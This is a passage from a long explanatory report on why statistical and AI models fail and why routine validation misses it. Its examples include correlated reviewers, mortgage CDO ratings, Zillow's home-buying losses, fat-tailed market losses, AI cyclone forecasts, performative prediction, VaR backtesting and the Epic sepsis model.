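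Hatmi, the student whose prize essay came up in the previous section, simulated a firm of 200 employees. He assumed that crises occur in 8% of quarters and that the AI becomes less reliable in those quarters. In the simulation, AI reduced average errors by 38% but raised worst-case quarterly losses by 56%. These figures show what follows from his assumptions and are not evidence about real firms. He calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. Whether models fail together in a crisis depends on how conditions change, which the next section covers.

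### When a correlated reviewer is still worth having

A correlated reviewer can still be useful. At r = 0.5, the reviewer in the first table catches 123 dangerous cases that the model missed. If each would have cost $50,000, the review avoids more than $6 million in losses, which may easily cover its cost. A budget that assumes 450 catches would overstate the benefit.

A weaker reviewer whose errors are independent of the model's can catch more of the model's misses than a stronger reviewer whose errors are correlated with them. If the weaker reviewer misses half of all dangerous cases, independently of the model, only 250 of the 10,000 get past both, compared with 377 for the stronger reviewer. But weaker reviewers usually raise more false alarms too. Suppose there are also 90,000 safe cases, and the stronger reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of them while the weaker one objects to 20%. The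 weaker reviewer then causes 16,200 more false alarms. If each takes $100 of staff time to resolve, the institution pays $1.62 million to catch 127 more dangerous cases, or nearly $13,000 for each. The extra spending is worthwhile only if a missed case costs more than that.

The result also depends on how the institution combines the opinions. If any reviewer can stop a case, a weak reviewer can't cancel a strong one's objection, but in a majority vote several weak reviewers can outvote a strong one. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the number of equivalent independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, but a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%. On a second set of 300 pairs, where those three judges averaged only 71%, the mixed panel was right on 71.3%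 and the three-judge panel on 68.0%. The differences are small for samples of this size, but they fit the idea that diversity helps most when the strongest reviewers aren't much better than the others.

Sometimes a single model is a better judge than a panel. On one of the datasets that Kohli used, the best model was right on 84.2% of questions and the panel of nine on 77.7%. But to know which model to pick, an institution needs to test them all on cases with known answers.

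## What goes wrong when conditions change or the model changes them

A model that passes an institution's tests on past cases with known answers can still fail in use. New cases may differ from the old ones, which statisticians call distribution shift, or an event may be more extreme than any on record. When people act on the model's output, they may change the outcome it was supposed to predict, which is a feedback effect. People who know how the models work may also game them, by adjusting the facts a model uses or by choosing whichever model gives the answer they want.

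### Mortgage defaults that move together

Before 2008, UBS relied on mortgage-security ratings that depended heavily on an assumption about how likely borrowers were to default at the same time.

Take a pool of ten equal mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and assume that the lender recovers nothing after a default. A bank sells claims on the pool in three slices, called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first two defaults and the middle tranche absorbs the third. The senior tranche loses money only if four or more borrowers default. If one borrower's default has nothing to do with another's, the chance of that is:

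1 − chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 defaults = 1 − (0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075 + 0.010) = 0.001

Now suppose house prices fall nationwide in one in ten five-year periods. Each borrower has a 32% chance of default in such a slump and 2% otherwise. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), so the model's estimate for each loan is still right. But the senior tranche now has about a 4% chance of loss, 40 times as high as before.

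CDOs, the repackaged securities that UBS held, made this mistake much worse. Suppose a bank combines the middle tranches of ten such pools in a CDO and sells a top tranche that loses money only if four or more of the ten fail.

| Chance of a loss | If defaults are independent | In a nationwide slump | Overall, allowing for slumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of one pool | 0.1% | 40% | 4% |
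| Top tranche of the CDO | 0.0003% | 98% | 10% |

The top of the CDO looks about 300 times safer than the senior tranche of a single pool if defaults are independent, but more than twice as risky once slumps are included. The rating agencies did allow for some correlation, but far less than actually occurred. The assumption about correlation mattered even more for real pools, which held thousands of loans, because if defaults were independent, the default rate in a pool that size would almost never stray far from its average.

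While house prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house or take out a new loan against it. When prices fall everywhere, most borrowers in trouble lose both options at once. Records from years of rising prices therefore contain few defaults and hardly any sign that defaults cluster.

An analyst who knew this could have recalculated the ratings for a nationwide fall in prices. But nobody could have worked out the probability of such a fall from the records. In the example, 20 years of data cover four five-year periods, and the chance that none of them contains a slump is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A record without a slump would be even more likely if slumps were rarer, so nobody can tell from it whether the senior tranche's risk is 4% or 0.4%.

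### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a home would sell for some months later. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and local prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. A model that extends the trend for six months predicts $437,000, so an offer of $415,000 seems to leave room for repairs and a profit. If growth slows to 0.3% a month, the home sells for about $407,000, and the company loses about $8,000 plus whatever it spent on repairs.

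In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. In November it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow (2021) expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably agreed to buy before it stopped signing new contracts. The chief executive, Rich Barton, closed the home-buying programme, cut a quarter of the company's staff, and said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

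Zillow's home-buying programme had looked successful by the usual measures. Its revenue rose 531% in a year to $1.17 billion, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow blamed a backlog of renovations when it paused purchases in October.

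Press reports after the closure said that Zillow, which wanted to buy more homes, had given its pricing staff less room to correct the algorithm's offers. Those staff might have noticed a cooling local market before it showed up in the data. But outsiders don't know how many offers the staff would have lowered, so they can't tell how much of the loss this would have prevented.

Investors sued Zillow, alleging that it failed to disclose how unpredictable its forecasts were, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse's summary of the complaint. The investors' law firm, Hagens Berman, listed the case as stayed in November 2024. Apart from these allegations, the purchase figures also gave grounds for worry. The stock of unsold homes grew by more than 6,600 in three months, and the longer a home waits for renovation, the further ahead Zillow has to forecast.

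Nobody could have known where prices would be six months later, but Zillow could have measured how far its six-month forecasts usually missed and limited its purchases so that it could afford errors of that size. It is also unclear from Barton's explanation whether the market had changed or the model had never been accurate enough for a business of that size.

### Losses of 25 standard deviations

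In August 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs announced that its GEO hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the expected wait for losses of various sizes if losses followed a bell curve.

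| Size of daily loss | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years |
| 4 standard deviations | 126 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years |
| 8 standard deviations | 6.4 trillion years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

If daily losses followed a normal distribution, a loss of 8 standard deviations would be expected less than once in about 14 billion years, the age of the universe, so even one should make people doubt the model rather than their luck. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies the same reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the losses a 10-standard-deviation event.

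The argument works for much smaller losses too. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that a bell curve describes a fund's losses. The only alternative is a curve with fatter tails, meaning more frequent extremes, on which a loss of 5 standard deviations happens on one day in 5,000. After a single loss of that size, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the bell curve is right = (0.99 ÷ 3,483,046) ÷ (0.99 ÷ 3,483,046 + 0.01 ÷ 5,000) = 12%

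A model can have the wrong standard deviation as well as the wrong curve. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) describes a share-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007. Measured against the strategy's returns in 2006, a calm year, this was a 7-standard-deviation event. If Goldman's estimate also came from a calm period and the true standard deviation was five times as large, its 25-standard-deviation days were really 5-standard-deviation days. On a bell curve, even those should come only once in about 14,000 years, so correcting the standard deviation would not have been enough to fix the model.

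Dowd and colleagues consider the objection that real losses have fat tails but dismiss it, because they think a 25-standard-deviation loss would still be practically impossible. That depends on which fat-tailed curve is used. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice, the probability of such a loss is about 1 in 74,000, or once in 300 years of trading. So Dowd and colleagues have very strong evidence against the bell curve, but their figures are little help in judging how rare the losses really were.

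By 2007, people in finance had good reason to distrust the bell curve, because US shares had fallen by more than 20% in one day in October 1987 and LTCM had later collapsed. But they could not have learned from past returns how bad August 2007 would be, and *WARNING* argues that a longer history would have helped little because markets keep changing. A bell curve may fit badly even when the data include a crash. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits one to the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022 and gets a standard deviation of 1.187%. By the paper's measure, the index lost 13.84% on 16 March 2020, nearly 12 standard deviations, even though the data included that day.

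### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers can test whether a model can learn about extreme events from moderate ones by removing the worst storms from its training data, whereas nobody can rerun a financial crisis to find out.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days. They took weather records from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data. They trained five copies of the model on the rest. For comparison, they trained five on the full records and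 five on records that had lost just as many samples but kept all the strong cyclones.

The researchers then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, the strongest class, with pressures below 970 hPa. Models trained on strong cyclones forecast these fairly well but tended to underestimate their strength. Models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. If a cyclone was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was unreliable.

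The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because all three groups of models did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. The loss of data can't explain the failure, because the models that had lost an equal amount of data on other weather did fine.

Training on storms from other regions helped if the physics was similar. A model trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still forecast some of them, apparently because it had learned from cyclones in other oceans. Training on deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help, since they form by a different mechanism.

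Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one type of event, and newer models do better in several ways. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared recent AI models with the main physics-based forecasting system of the European weather centre ECMWF. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast cyclone position better than the ECMWF system for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, and the physics-based system forecast storm strength more accurately. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models beat the same system on heat extremes, including record-breaking ones. They argue that many earlier reports of AI failures came from unsuitable comparisons between single-value forecasts.

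That criticism applies less to the study by Sun and colleagues, which compared versions of the same model that differed only in their training. A local heat record may also resemble events in other places, so forecasting such records well doesn't show that a model can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere.

One remedy is to create the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its minimum pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms could serve as training data or help emergency planners, provided the model that produces them remains realistic in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

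A forecaster can compare a cyclone's current pressure with the lowest in the training data and distrust the model once the pressure falls below that. This check does not help when the forecast starts while the cyclone is still weak, because its pressure is within the range of the training data. A forecaster who knew that the training data lacked very strong cyclones could suspect that the model would underestimate them, but could not tell which weak cyclones would become that strong.

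### How forced sales raise measured risk

Unlike a weather forecast, a market model can change what it describes, because the people who use it can move prices when they act on it. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) applies that term to shocks that a system generates or amplifies itself. In its basic example, falling prices bring traders closer to their limits, which forces them to sell, and the sales push prices down further. VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* adds that measured risk rises as prices fall, which makes firms cut their holdings again.

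Suppose 20 banks each hold $430 million of the same bonds. Each has a VaR limit of $10 million, which it reaches when the standard deviation of daily price changes is 1%.

1. Bad news lowers the price by 3%, so each holding is worth $417 million.
2. The fall enters the data, and the banks' models raise the standard deviation to 1.2%. The most a bank may now hold is $10 million ÷ (0.012 × 2.33), or $358 million.
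3. Each bank sells $59 million of bonds to get back within its limit, and together they sell $1.2 billion.
4. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 2%, it falls by another 2.4%. If this raises the standard deviation to 1.4%, the maximum holding drops to $307 million, and each bank has to sell another $43 million.

A single bank selling $59 million would have lowered the price by only about 0.1%, which its model could safely ignore if the other 19 banks weren't selling at the same time. *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2001) criticized the risk systems then in use, which estimated risk from past data alone, for ignoring the effect of simultaneous sales.

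Danielsson and Shin compare the process to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. When the footbridge swayed slightly, everyone on it adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it sway more. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more were added. Tests with a small crowd would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, a trading strategy may have a good record while few people use it.

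Before the crash of October 1987, many funds followed "portfolio insurance", a set of rules for selling shares as prices fell. In the three trading days before the crash, the market dropped by about 10%. Under their hedging models, the funds should have made about $12 billion of sales, but they had made only about $4 billion by the weekend. Someone who knew the rules and how much money followed them could have estimated how much selling was still to come on Monday. But informal rules of the same type added to the pressure, and no one had a full count of those. Danielsson and Shin think it reasonable to treat risk as external when traders hold diverse opinions and positions. The danger grows when most traders agree on where prices are going and have made similar bets.

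Endogenous risk may also explain some losses that seem impossible on a bell curve. In *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012), risk-sensitive trading rules can produce fat-tailed losses even if every outside shock follows a bell curve. A fund that estimates its risk from years with few forced sales will then underestimate its losses in a year with many.

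AI could strengthen these feedbacks. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, warned that it could amplify market swings and create new extreme risks, partly because of dangers nobody has thought to prepare for. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) think AI could stabilise or destabilise the financial system, depending on how severe the event is, what objectives people give the AI, and how market participants respond to each other. They expect future crises to be more intense because AI reacts to shocks quickly. In 1987, funds that rebalanced once a day left people time to see the sales coming, whereas automated traders might complete the same sales in minutes.

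Nagaraj and Lee add that AI agents built on one language model share its faults, however many agents there are. If agents also defer to each other more under stress, they can start acting alike without a shared external shock. These arguments are theoretical and use numerical parameters that Nagaraj and Lee call illustrative, so they don't show how likely such a crisis is.

### Predictions that help to cause the outcome

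Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their example is a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose that for one group of borrowers:

default rate = 3% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The bank predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and 5% do. It retrains the model on the new data and predicts 5%, but 5.5% default. After more rounds the prediction settles at 6%, because 3% + 0.5 × 6% = 6%. At this stable point, retraining leaves the model unchanged because it is already the best model for the data that its use produces.

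A stable point does not always have the lowest performative risk, which is the model's average error on the data that its use produces. One measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted default rate and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (stable) | 6% | 0.056 |
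| 4% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 0% | 3% | 0.030 |

The stable prediction of 6% matches the group's default rate exactly but has the largest error of the three. It raises the default rate to 6%, from 3% when the bank predicts 0%, and the higher rate makes it harder to guess which borrowers will default. Predicting 0% isn't a good choice either, because the bank would then charge nothing to cover the 3% who still default. But a validator who looked only at predictions and outcomes would find nothing wrong with the 6% prediction.

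Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable point if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure meets some technical conditions. The weaker the response, the closer a stable point is to the lowest risk. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. If the formula used 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions would go from 4% to 7.8% to 12.4% and keep rising.

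Later work removed most of these conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a stable equilibrium however people respond, provided the algorithm can choose at random among several models. At this equilibrium, the models shape the data so that their predictions look optimal in hindsight. This is reassuring about runaway feedback, but it also means that a model may have a good record partly because it influenced the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise describes predictors that influence outcomes and still match them so well that no practical test can distinguish the predictions from the outcomes.

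The bank could test for the effect by offering a lower rate to a random sample of similar borrowers and comparing their defaults with those of the rest. Without such a trial, it could suspect that high rates cause defaults but could not measure the size of the effect. If every borrower with a 6% prediction paid the same high rate, the bank would have no records of similar borrowers who paid a lower one.

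### Gaming the inputs or the choice of model

People who want a particular result may also change the information they give the model. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction, since the choice of model again affects the data. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that research on performative prediction makes general assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, whereas other research on gaming starts from what each person stands to gain. In the second approach, a loan applicant will alter an input if she gains more from the loan than she loses by making the change.

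Suppose a lender approves applicants who have three months' income in savings. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 have the savings and 2% of them will default, while 8% of the other 200 will. Once the rule becomes known, 100 of the 200 borrow money from relatives for a week so that their accounts show the right balance. The lender now approves 900 people, and its default rate is:

(800 × 2% + 100 × 8%) ÷ 900 = 2.7%

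Using the rule has made savings a worse guide to risk. Some applicants may respond by saving more, which makes them safer borrowers, but others may borrow the money, and the lender can't be sure from one balance which a particular applicant did. It could notice a sudden cluster of accounts just above the required amount, or ask for a year of statements.

A model can suffer a similar loss even if nobody misleads it. Suppose half of a home-buying company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners know their homes better than the company does, so 30% accept the offers that are too high and only 10% accept the others. On the homes it actually buys, the company overpays by an average of:

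(0.3 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $20,000) ÷ 0.4 = $10,000

The pricing model's errors average out to zero across all offers, but the company loses money because owners choose which offers to accept. Zillow faced the same problem in principle, though its published losses do not show how much this problem contributed.

An institution can also game the choice of model. JPMorgan's traders did this, intentionally or not, when they replaced a VaR model that put them over their limit. Sellers of mortgage securities could similarly choose which agencies to pay for a rating. Picking the lowest estimate tends to understate risk even if every model is unbiased. Suppose the true chance of a loss is 3%, and three models each estimate it with independent, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the three estimates will average about 2.2%. With ten models, the lowest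 will average about 1.5%.

A validator who tests only the model a bank chose may find that its method is sound, its code is correct and its developers acted honestly, but she can't tell how much of its low risk estimate is due to luck. She would need to know how many other models the bank tried and what estimates they gave, so the bank has to keep the models it rejected.

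## Why routine testing can fail to notice a failing model

A validator who compares a model's estimates with what happened may still miss the failures described in the previous section. A year of results is often too little to tell a good model from a bad one. The results may also leave out the cases that matter, or reflect what people did in response to the model.

### Backtesting a VaR model over a year

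The Basel Committee's capital rules let banks use their own VaR models, and its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a standard backtest for them. The bank counts how many times in the last 250 trading days it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. Each such day is called an exception, and a correct model produces 250 × 0.01, or 2.5, exceptions on average.

A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the supervisor normally does nothing. A model with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and the bank must hold more capital unless it can show that the model is sound. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, and the supervisor presumes that it is faulty. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019) gives the chance of each result for models of different quality.

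| True share of days with an exception | Average number in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should stays inside it about 44% of the time.

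Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 banks, of which 80 have a correct model and 20 have one with a 2% exception rate. After a year, about 80 banks will be in the green zone, and about nine of those will have a faulty model. Of the 20 or so banks outside it, about nine will have a correct model. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at four exceptions, the share of 2% models that stay in the green zone would fall to 26%, but 24% of correct models would fall outside it.

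The committee accepts that no single threshold avoids both errors, so it uses three zones. It still prefers a clear but imperfect rule to leaving everything to the supervisor's judgement. Testing over 1,000 days would help. The committee's method would then start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with a true exception rate of 2% would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank has probably changed both its portfolio and its model.

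If losses follow a bell curve, the errors that the test misses are also fairly small. A model with a 2% exception rate understates VaR by only about 12%. The test is much better at finding large errors. If a spreadsheet mistake like JPMorgan's halved a 99% VaR, the bank would expect about 30 exceptions a year and would reach the red zone in about four months, but JPMorgan used its new model for a little over three months.

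The test is weakest on rare, very large losses. A desk that sells insurance against a market crash might earn a little every day and lose $300 million about once in ten years. Its 99% VaR can be correct and close to zero, and the model will pass nearly every annual backtest. A crash counts as one exception, the same as a loss $1 million above VaR. The committee tells supervisors to consider the size of a loss, but they can do so only after it has happened.

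Even the number of exceptions depends on what the bank includes in its results. If a desk with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees the same day, its overall loss is $9 million and the day does not count as an exception. The committee therefore urges banks to run a second backtest, on what they would have gained or lost if they had held the previous evening's positions unchanged.

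### What a record without failures shows

Some tests produce no failures at all. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) applies this to AI agents that help banks validate models. Twelve clean cases still allow a failure rate of up to about 22%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 299. When the number of clean cases, n, is larger, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

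A system with a 22% failure rate would pass 12 cases in a row about one time in 20. The 22% is not an estimate of this system's failure rate, which may be zero. A manager who already had good reasons to trust the system can go on trusting it, but the 12 cases add very little to those reasons.

The test cases also have to be independent. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with 12 case families and two variants of each, and treats variants in the same family as related because an agent that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the other. A bank that tests a credit model on 300 slightly altered copies of the same loan file has far less evidence than the formula suggests.

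### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases get an outcome, or label.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than two years. When the lender introduces the model, many of these people are in insecure work. Three years later employers are competing for staff, and most people with a new job have moved for better pay.

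| Per 1,000 applicants | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 700 |
| Approved and repaid | 665 | 672 |
| Refused | 300 | 300 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 180 | 60 |
| Measured accuracy (approved applicants only) | 95% | 96% |
| True accuracy (all applicants) | 84.5% | 73.2% |

The lender sees its accuracy improve slightly, but it now turns away 240 good customers, up from 120, and has no record of any of them repaying. Retraining the model on recent loans won't correct this, because none of those loans went to people with a new job. If the refused group had instead become riskier, the lender would notice only after it relaxed the rule to win more business.

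The lender could approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the fourth year, about 12 of 15 such borrowers would repay, strongly suggesting that the rule was out of date. In the first year, however, nine of the 15 would have defaulted, so this test can be expensive. Credit records may show how refused applicants did with other lenders, but not if every lender uses the same model and refuses the same people. Angelova and colleagues addressed a similar gap in bail cases by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, and a bank whose loan officers differ in strictness could try the same.

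### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital staff treat patients before anyone knows whether a warning was right, and the treatment affects what later appears in the record. This has made it hard to tell how well one widely used American model works.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score gets too high. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

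Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

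Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But it measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases.

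In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters by changing only which of the model's scores they counted, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
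| Also before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise because of the order, and the evaluation would then count this as a correct prediction. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered some treatment or test before the patient met the criteria. When the model had to warn staff before any such order, it did slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of the drop may be because hospitals have less information about a patient early in the stay, which would make those predictions harder for any model.

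Results elsewhere were also mixed. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

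Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, which was about as good as Epic had reported or better. The first version's AUC at the same sites was 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

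This is good evidence that the second version is better, but the new figures have weaknesses of the same kind as the old ones. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's low score counted as correct. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the study's definition. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy, but they point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that any such effect was small. Only the new version was sending alerts during the study, so the effect would mainly have favoured that version.

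The study also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A hospital can avoid contamination from alerts by running the model silently, without showing its scores to staff. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alarms for each correct one. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out their earlier false alarms. Checking the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed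 within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one. The locally tuned versions at the four health systems did better on a similar measure, at 0.75 to 0.86.

### Models that look worse because they work

Treatment can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, and 200 of them would develop a dangerous condition without extra care. If staff ignore the alerts, 20% of the flagged patients fall ill and the model looks useful. If staff respond and prevent half of the cases, only 10% fall ill, and the model seems to have lost half its precision. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) warns that successful use can make a model's predictions inaccurate in this way.

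*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, preprint) reports a simulation in which alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The model had not changed, but its measured precision was off by about 65% of its true value. A hospital that trusted the measured precision might abandon a model that was saving lives.

Ansari and colleagues compare several remedies. Withholding scores for randomly chosen patients gives a clean comparison, but it becomes hard to justify ethically once staff depend on the model. Tracking how patients do overall avoids that problem, but patients may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the model. Their own method estimates how many flagged patients would have fallen ill without the extra treatment and corrects the accuracy figures accordingly. It recovered the true figures in their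 simulations, but using it in a real hospital would require assuming that everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill is known, and nobody can fully test that assumption.

### Estimates of events that have never happened

Sepsis is common enough for researchers to argue about thousands of cases, but for some risks there are no cases. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, has separate guidance in *Credit risk* (2026) on validating models for loans that hardly ever default. If a bank has 200 such loans for five years without a default, it has 1,000 loan-years of data, and the formula above gives an upper limit of 0.3% a year for the default rate. That limit is too low if the loans would default together in a crisis. The bank may have assumed a rate of 0.05%. The chance of seeing no defaults is about 61% at that rate and 37% at 0.1%,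 so the clean record does little to tell the two rates apart, although the higher one doubles the expected loss.

The problem is worse for catastrophes. A chemical plant might have two cooling pumps, either of which can prevent an explosion. Engineers have tested each pump many times and found that it fails on 1 start in 100. They assume the failures are independent, so their risk model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. A reviewer visits the pump room and sees that both pumps run on the same power supply, which is down 1/500 of the time. The chance that both fail is therefore about 1 in 480, or about 21 times the model's estimate.

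Suppose the plant needs the pumps once a year and has run for 20 years without an explosion. The chance of that record was 99.8% if the engineers were right and 96% if the reviewer is right. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now favour the engineers by only 51% to 49%, and another 20 safe years would hardly change that. The safety record is almost no help in choosing between the estimates, but inspecting the wiring settles the question in an afternoon.

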